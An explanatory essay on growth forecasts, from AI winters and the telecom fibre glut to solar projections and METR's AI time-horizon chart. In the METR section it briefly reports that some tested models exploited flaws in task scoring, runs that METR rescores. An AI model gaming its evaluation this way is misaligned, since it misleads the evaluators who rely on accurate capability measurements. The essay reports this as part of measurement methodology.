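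Haigh denies that there was a first AI winter. Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than its parent society's, and English-language books mentioned AI more and more often. His figures show that interest survived, which popular histories miss, but membership doesn't measure funding, and the best-known laboratories did lose some funding.

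Researchers became skeptical first, followed by funders. Bar-Hillel published his doubts about machine translation by 1960, six years before the panel reported. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% put human-level AI more than 50 years away and only 27% expected it within 20. Journalists seem to have been last, judging by Life, whose article appeared four years after translation research lost its funding.

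### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

The promises of the second boom were narrower. An expert system applies hand-written rules to one specialised problem, such as diagnosing blood infections. Feigenbaum, by now a Stanford professor, developed the method with his students. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran them on test cases, then traced each mistake to the rules responsible and asked the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

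The evidence was also better this time, because a customer was saving money. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), to turn customers' orders into working configurations of its VAX machines. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first version had 480 rules and that DEC put its yearly savings from XCON and a sister program at over $40 million. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, the chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each, which suggests that DEC's savings were untypical. The same textbook says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

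Governments joined the boom because they feared a rival. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Western governments also responded, though none had seen a working Fifth Generation computer. Britain set up the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, which restored funding cut after Lighthill's report, and the European Community began a programme called ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years, and promised Congress military products such as self-driving vehicles.

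Researchers again had doubts before their backers did. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, while start-ups were multiplying and salaries were rising, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of a "deep unease" among the field's older members. He described a worst case for the next five years in which the military vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups folded and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

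Some journalists were sceptical as well. In 1982 Fortune asked whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of the article was about how hard even simple programs were to build. Two years later it reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, thought expert systems were largely 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

### Why the customers left

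The makers of specialised computers failed first. Many AI programs were written in a language called Lisp, and two companies that grew out of MIT, Lisp Machines and Symbolics, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Their market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for much less. Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Moore's law, the one real exponential trend in the industry, had wiped out their advantage and so helped to end the boom.

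Buyers of expert-system software left for a different reason. They had bought it to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. Even at $200,000 each, a generous estimate, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so the savings DEC claimed could still have far exceeded the cost. Few other companies had a problem as large and as well defined as configuring VAX computers.

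Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas whose practicality was disputed, and both reached the market through start-ups with university connections, but databases made Oracle one of the world's most successful software companies. In 1982, whether ordinary customers could run a product without its inventors was a better guide to its prospects than enthusiasm or the hype cycle, neither of which would have distinguished the two.

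Government funding fell more slowly. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 after spending more than $400 million, and offered the software free to anyone. By 2010, English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

Several promises of the second boom later came true by other means. DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for self-driving cars, and DARPA's speech recognition projects went well even at the time. Computers now converse in ordinary language, as Japan's planners had hoped, but they learned to do so from text rather than from hand-written rules. Cyc, the most ambitious project to write such rules, still continues. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began it in the 1980s to give computers common sense. It now holds 30 million rules but has not produced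 the general learner he wanted.

### First successes and measured trends

Neither boom rested on the modern growth argument. Simon mentioned the speed of research, but his evidence was a list of separate achievements, with no quantity he could plot against time. If he had plotted one, he might have seen reason for caution. Dreyfus observed that in the nine years after a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a reduced board, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

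This weakens the booms as a precedent for doubting today's trends, because many measured doublings are much more evidence than a first step. But a long record of growth answers only part of Dreyfus's objection, since the tree-climber's height also rises steadily until he reaches the top. The rest of the objection is that early data do not reveal the ceiling, which Sandberg also found with S-curves.

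DARPA came closer to a growth argument. In its Strategic Computing Initiative, it assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved enormously, but the rule-based methods still did not work well enough. Neural networks, which few AI researchers were studying when the programme began, later gained a great deal from faster computers. Rising computing power therefore helped some methods far more than others, and nobody could have predicted which from hardware trends alone.

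The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to estimate when computers would match the brain's. In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to do so by 2010. Machines at that price did exceed his estimate of the brain's computing power by then, but human-level AI had not arrived. The trend he extrapolated had continued, and his mistake was assuming that computing power was the quantity that mattered. These forecasts had little to do with the enthusiasm for expert systems, and their failure did not cause the collapse.

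Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted exponential growth but still doubted the forecasts. He wrote in 1963 that people extrapolate along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative. In the same article he called the prospect of machines cleverer than people "a long way in the future", because the machines of the day were so limited and it was so hard to program a computer for problems of any generality.

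## Internet traffic and solar power as growth claims put to investors

Unlike the promoters of the two early AI booms, telecoms companies in the late 1990s had a doubling time to show their backers. They raised money on the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim was false, but most investors believed it. In the following decade, the world's solar capacity did double every two or three years, though the best-known energy forecaster kept projecting that installations would level off. Venture capitalists who bet on clean energy still lost much of their money.

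### From a network company to a government report

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest Internet backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks. In a 1997 paper published by the software company Inktomi, UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen (2002), in the Wall Street Journal investigation *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, found no earlier formal mention of the figure.

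The US Commerce Department used an estimate of Internet traffic growth twice in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, its April 1998 report on information technology. The chapter on building the Internet credited the estimate to UUNET, but the introduction stated as fact that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The Associated Press then reported this as something "the government said". A month later, *Every 100 Days* (Curt, 1998), a local newspaper column, observed that this was the line from the report that had stuck.

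The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, also repeated the figure. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for it in both agencies' reports, so readers who saw the number in several respectable places were still seeing only one company's estimate.

### What the claim implied

A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so traffic would have to grow by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, every year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, checked this against the evidence they could find. Network companies kept their traffic figures to themselves, so Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, estimated the total in several ways:

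- About 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and receiving 5,000 bits a second, would generate roughly 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least twice that.
- The public exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. If they handled 30% of backbone traffic, the total was about 4,000.
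- The network company MCI reported carrying about 740 terabytes a month. With a market share of 20% to 30%, that implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700.

Each estimate includes some guesswork, especially about the shares, but the estimates agree to within a factor of two. Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that traffic had roughly doubled in 1997. The table starts from their figure for December 1996 and compares the claim with their estimates for later years, in terabytes a month.

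| December | If traffic doubled every 100 days | Estimated from network data |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 236,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 20,000–35,000 |

By the end of 2000, the claim overstated traffic by a factor of more than a thousand. People could see that something was wrong without access to a network. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started from the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994 and let traffic double every three months, the most commonly quoted version of the claim. After six years, each of the world's 500 million Internet users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Doubling every 100 days instead gives about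 360,000 bits a second, still 13 times what the modems could carry.

### Why people believed it

The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about 100-fold in total, or doubled every 110 days. It grew this fast because web browsers had opened the Internet to people outside universities, pictures took up far more bandwidth than text, and Internet providers had begun to charge a flat rate. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its pace in the early 1990s. Coffman and Odlyzko traced the Commerce Department's figure, which it reported more than a year after the rapid growth had ended, to the Inktomi paper, which used no data from after 1996.

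Few people could see the slowdown because public measurement of traffic had stopped just before the spurt. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the internet backbone and published its traffic until the end of 1994, when private companies took over.

UUNET's executives may also have meant the capacity of the company's own network, or how much its links could carry, rather than Internet traffic. Odlyzko (2010), writing to a mailing list for network engineers, concluded that this was mostly what they meant from 1997 to 2001. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied that it had meant to mislead anyone, and said the number was the rate at which it was expanding to keep up with orders. That explanation does not fit every statement, since UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post in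 September 2000 that "Internet usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

Experienced engineers at the large networks could tell, from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and from talking to equipment suppliers, that UUNET was not growing at anything like the claimed rate. Many told Odlyzko years later that they had rolled their eyes at the claim, as he reports in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010). They kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to a small profession and some because the story helped them win budgets. Managers at Genuity, another network company, feared that admitting to slower growth would make people think they were losing customers to rivals.

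Odlyzko saw the same thing at AT&T, where he worked. Its Internet division had been telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year, and in late 2000 he persuaded the division's staff that it only doubled. This was good news for AT&T, whose own traffic was growing fourfold a year, because it meant that the company's market share was doubling. Many of the staff seemed disappointed, because the belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

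In May 2000, O'Dell gave a talk at Stanford whose title warned of "the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world". According to Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, he said traffic had grown a millionfold from 1993 to 1999 and would grow at least another millionfold in five years, and added, "If you aren't scared, you don't understand." Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates put the growth over the same six years at less than 2,000-fold. Laboratory experiments show that exponential growth bias is real, but telling doubters that they can't think exponentially gives them no reason to believe a particular curve, and O'Dell's audience would have done better to trust its instincts.

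### The fibre glut

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months implied to investors that companies could not lay too much fibre-optic cable. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited that growth rate to financial analysts as proof that American fibre could not possibly meet demand within a few years. More than a dozen companies built expensive long-distance networks.

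The industry's potential capacity did grow exponentially, partly because engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one strand of glass, each carrying a separate signal. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 the length of American long-distance fibre grew 5-fold and the capacity of each strand 100-fold. Total capacity could therefore grow 500-fold, while demand grew about 4-fold.

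The demand figure is easy to reconstruct. In 1997 the Internet made up only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Companies' private lines made up 45% and grew by about 40% a year, and telephone calls made up the other 45% and grew by 10%. Over four years, that gives

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

Crowe's conclusion followed from his premise. If Internet traffic had grown 12.5-fold a year, demand would have risen almost 2,500-fold, and 500 times the capacity would have been far too little.

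When the boom ended, bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world. Dreazen put the share of American fibre in use at 2.7% in 2002. That October, FCC chairman Michael Powell told investors of nearly 500,000 lost jobs, a reported $2 trillion of lost market value and more than 60 bankruptcies, including WorldCom's (Powell, 2002). Telecoms shares lost $4 trillion worldwide, according to Noam (2006).

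The traffic claim did not cause all of this. WorldCom had also falsified its accounts, and Couper, Hejkal and Wolman argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003) that the episode can be understood only by also considering changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law had opened local telephone markets to new competitors, many of which failed. Powell thought investors should have seen that the businesses were unsound. The losses on long-distance fibre depended most directly on the claim, and Odlyzko estimates that about $100 billion was wasted on this fibre in the United States.

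The fibre was still usable. American universities formed a company that bought more than 2,500 miles of unused routes from Level 3 (Corbato and Cotter, 2005). Google began acquiring thousands of miles of its own at about the same time, according to Datamation's *Rise of the Googlenet*. By 2006, as home broadband and Internet calls spread, companies were putting more of the idle fibre to use. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) described this as another case of a speculative boom paying for infrastructure that others later got for a small fraction of its original cost. In 2026 Verizon announced a deal worth more than $1 billion to supply unused fibre to Google, mainly to connect data centres for AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026).

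Coffman and Odlyzko were also too optimistic. In 1998 they saw no reason for traffic to stop doubling every year within the next decade. By 2002 Vint Cerf, an Internet pioneer then at WorldCom, expected growth as low as 40% for the following year. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long, ongoing decline in the growth rate.

### Solar forecasts that were always too low

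The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes long-range scenarios every year in its World Energy Outlook. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist cited this projection in June 2024, along with one Greenpeace made in 2009. The 2010 projection in the table comes from a 2015 review of the IEA's record by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell.

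| Projection | Solar capacity expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 gigawatts by 2030 | Reached in 2016 |
| IEA, 2010 | 180 gigawatts by 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| Greenpeace, 2009 | 921 gigawatts by 2030 | Passed by 2022 |

The IEA's forecast that solar capacity would grow from 23 to 244 gigawatts in 21 years implied adding about 10.5 gigawatts a year. The world added about 17 in 2010 alone. For more than a decade, each new IEA forecast started from the latest yearly installations, which were higher than the previous forecast had expected, and assumed they would stay almost flat. Capacity reached 1,419 gigawatts in 2023, nearly six doublings in 14 years, or one every two years and four months.

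The IEA's modellers knew how compound growth works, so exponential growth bias is an unlikely explanation. The agency says its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced, and solar power in 2009 depended on subsidies that were due to shrink or expire, which was a serious reason for caution. When Spain cut its subsidies, installations there fell from more than 2.5 gigawatts in 2008 to a small fraction of that in 2009. But other governments kept stepping in, and the price of panels fell by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made doubled. Six doublings cut the price by about three-quarters, which made further subsidies cheaper and eventually unnecessary in sunny places. A scenario limited to existing and announced policies therefore left out much of what was driving the growth. Many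 readers used it as a forecast, and they had good reason to stop once actual growth had exceeded it several years in a row.

### The clean-technology bust

Some investors did believe in the growth. In 2007 John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had backed Google and Amazon, said in a widely watched talk that green technology could be the biggest economic opportunity of the century. Venture capitalists put more than $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to a 2016 study for the MIT Energy Initiative by Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan.

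Solyndra, a Californian company, is the best-known failure. Ordinary panels use purified silicon, which cost more than $400 a kilogram at its peak in 2008, and Solyndra designed a panel without it. Investors put in about $1 billion, and the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan. Then new silicon plants opened, mostly in Asia, and the price fell below $40 by the end of 2011. Solyndra lost its advantage and filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, a year when the world installed more solar panels than ever before.

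Large makers of conventional panels also failed. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012, and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech, which had been the largest panel maker, followed in 2013. Between 2008 and 2011 yearly installations rose about fivefold, from 6 gigawatts to 30, while the price of a panel fell from about $4 a watt to about $1. Total revenue from panels therefore rose by only about a quarter, and it was spread across many more factories.

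Gaddy and his colleagues blame the mismatch between venture capital and this kind of business. Venture funds want their money back within about five years, but a new solar material takes longer to develop and needs a factory costing hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knows whether it will sell. The product is a commodity, so buyers won't pay extra for a clever design. Energy software start-ups did better, as did Tesla, the major exception among clean-technology investments of the period, which sold cars under its own name.

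Unlike the telecoms builders, who had overestimated demand, the solar investors were right about it. Supply still grew faster than demand because the convincing growth curve also attracted competitors. Prices collapsed in both industries, and most of the benefit went to the people who used the bandwidth or the panels.

### What an outsider could have checked

A sceptic in 1998 could have noticed that the figures for Internet traffic growth came from WorldCom, which sold Internet capacity, and that its statements were inconsistent. Its head of Internet operations said in a single interview that revenue was doubling every year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold, although prices had barely changed. Odlyzko points out that Global Crossing, a rival selling much the same service, gave a growth rate of 2-fold a year when WorldCom was giving 10-fold. Independent figures were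 also available from SWITCH, the Swiss university network, whose traffic on its link to the United States grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of that link in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above trend, so a shortage of bandwidth had not been hiding enormous demand.

Solar panels are easier to count than internet traffic, and many groups counted them, including trade associations, national governments and the IEA. Anyone could compare an old edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook with the newest one and see that the agency's projections were lower than its own later data.

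The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days also rested on only two unusual years, with slower growth before and after. The solar trend had lasted for decades, through changes of government and several collapses in national markets. By Lindy's law, the solar trend deserved much more confidence, though the rule could not have predicted when either trend would slow.

It also helped to ask what was driving the growth and whether it could continue. Internet traffic had grown in 1995 and 1996 as millions of people went online for the first time, which they could do only once. Coffman and Odlyzko noted that another 100-fold rise in the number of users would need more people than there are on Earth. Solar power was growing because more production lowered prices, which brought in more buyers. This could continue for a good deal longer if governments kept paying until panels could compete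 without support, though nobody could be sure of that in 2009. An outsider who had made these checks might reasonably have expected a figure between the IEA's 244 gigawatts and Greenpeace's 921, which would still have been too low.

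## The METR time-horizon chart

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which gave the first measure of AI ability comparable to counts of Internet traffic or solar panels. METR measured tasks by how long they take people, and found that the length of task a leading model could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart soon became the standard evidence for claims of exponential AI progress.

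### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person between one second and 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that carries the current chart, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, METR counts the task as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

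Each AI model then attempts every task several times. The number was about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and is now six. METR's staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them. They then fit a curve for the model's chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Forecasters fit the same kind of curve, a logistic, to growth, but METR uses it to show how a single model's success rate varies with task length, so it has nothing to do with progress slowing down. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and at 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

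A b of 1 roughly fits the early results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that tasks models can do half the time become tasks they can do 80% of the time after 14 months, or two doublings. In the last step, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time of 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%.

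Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when the study appeared, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues concluded that if the results carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, or just under four years at seven months per doubling.

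### From 50 minutes to a working week

Since then, time horizons have doubled much faster than once every seven months. The table compares METR's later estimates with two projections, each starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute time horizon and assuming a constant doubling time.

| Model | METR's estimate appeared | Estimated horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
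| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 55 min | 1 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 20 min | 2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 2 h 30 min | 5 h 40 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 h | 6 h | 27 h |

METR changed its tasks twice in this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the changes are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

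Even forecasters who knew the chart well underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case the faster pace was real. Seven weeks later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 stood at five. By November the longest horizon was at the top of her range.

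Cotra extended the curve correctly, but progress was faster than the curve, so her mistake was not exponential growth bias. Experts and superforecasters made a similar error in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey a few months later.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks in a test, the test cannot show how far beyond them its ability extends. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the original pace. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

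The replacement came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence. METR had added tasks that take people far longer and open-ended tasks that a computer cannot easily mark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment.

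### What people took the hours to mean

The chart owed much of its popularity to its unit, because a day's work is easier to understand than a 70% score on a science test. The scenario *AI 2027* built on the same idea, and one commentator called the time-horizon plot "the most important chart in the world". The chart spread more widely than METR's caveats about it.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The most common misreading is that it measures how long an AI model can work alone. When AI models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in three hours. A model could also run unattended for 30 hours and have a short horizon, if it spent the time on many small jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because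 a thousand people could each solve one.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an explainer on such errors titled "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told its reporter, Grace Huckins, that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". A month later, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted Von Arx and listed several major misunderstandings. He concluded that AI would probably cause more disorder than sceptics believed but affect the economy less than most enthusiasts predicted.

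Two other misreadings concern how much a model can do. METR's tasks are nearly all about computing, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses such a model for one kind of work may therefore find it almost perfect or almost useless.

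The people METR timed were also new to each task. An employee who already knows a project would probably be faster, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

Headlines leave out most of this. Faisal's says that AI can finish a week's worth of human work. The article's opening adds that models fall short on judgment, but neither the headline nor the opening mentions that the week is measured at 50% success. Coverage has also misstated the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's finding as four months, but METR had reported seven and suggested that the pace might have quickened.

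### Is the trend real?

Critics who doubt the measurements dispute the premise that the trend is real. Their best evidence is how few long tasks METR had. Even after METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026). METR acknowledged that it had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks did narrow the uncertainty, lowering the top of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

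METR's own checks found other weak points. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Failures on easy tasks strongly affect the standard curve and make it too flat. This may help explain why the longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was only 1.5 hours when Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an eightfold gap that had earlier been fourfold. Leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed the results for other models.

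That last result supports the complaint in *How to game the METR plot* that a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks without making its models better at much else. The post, which has a section headed "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025", also suggests that the horizon adds little information beyond a plain success rate. It still calls measuring models by task length a good idea.

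The human completion times are also open to question. *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, objects that METR's sample of human testers was small and biased. METR also leaves out people who gave up, although a task that half of people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest.

In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. It found that counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired had all been faster or slower than usual, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

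If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down on a logarithmic chart but keeps its slope. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach any given task length by about eight months at the original pace and four months at the recent one. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. Their faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the measured growth would be too slow.

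Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. The statistical review *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that the time a task takes humans predicts quite well whether AI models will fail it, but that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases. A short burst of fast growth may therefore mean that models were moving through an easier range of METR's tasks.

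None of these objections disproves the growth. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours instead of 12, it would still have been almost three times what the seven-month trend implied. The critics have a much better case against comparing two models released a few months apart, because the uncertainty about each model's horizon is often larger than the difference between the two horizons.

### Will it continue?

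The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that exponential growth has happened but disputes that it will last. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls the usual inference from METR's chart the trillion-pound baby fallacy, and applies the same label to projections of Anthropic's revenue. A seven-pound baby that kept doubling its weight every five months would weigh a trillion pounds before its sixteenth birthday.

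People have seen other babies grow up, so they know that babies stop growing, and roughly when and at what size. Nobody has watched another AI industry reach its full size, so the comparison can't be used to predict when a slowdown will come.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, presents an S-curve that turned in June 2025. Such a curve can at most double after its turning point. By June 2025, METR had estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. A curve that turned near that level would never go far above four hours, but the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is already 5.3 hours. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

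The paper also argues that gains will slow when the latest training technique stops producing them, and the failure of that fit does not refute this. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a more specific version of the argument. In reinforcement learning, a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Companies could increase the computing power used for this many times over within a year while it was a small share of their total, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore forecast that growth would fall back towards the older pace in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

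AI's own contribution to research could push the other way. In October 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main conclusion, in the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase was probably due to AI doing research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

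Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are better placed than investors were with WorldCom's traffic figures, because an independent group has seen Anthropic's data, but they still cannot check whether METR's conclusion is right.

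### Does task length matter?

The most damaging criticism of METR's chart concerns the third premise of the growth argument, that the measured quantity matters. Marcus objects in *The latest AI scaling graph* that results on software need not hold for other kinds of thinking. Companies can generate unlimited practice problems in programming, because a computer can check the answers, but not in most other fields. Marcus accepts that METR did not claim otherwise, and blames the people who shared the chart on social media. He also calls METR's collection of tasks potentially very valuable.

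METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this objection by applying a rougher version of the method to other tests, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single number describes what AI can do.

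A task's messiness matters as much as its subject. METR had rated its original tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, and no model in the 2025 study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. The essay in Transformer argues that this should have been the headline result. Much better models have appeared since, so the 30% is out of date, but METR's chart still leaves out most of what makes office work messy. METR warns that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

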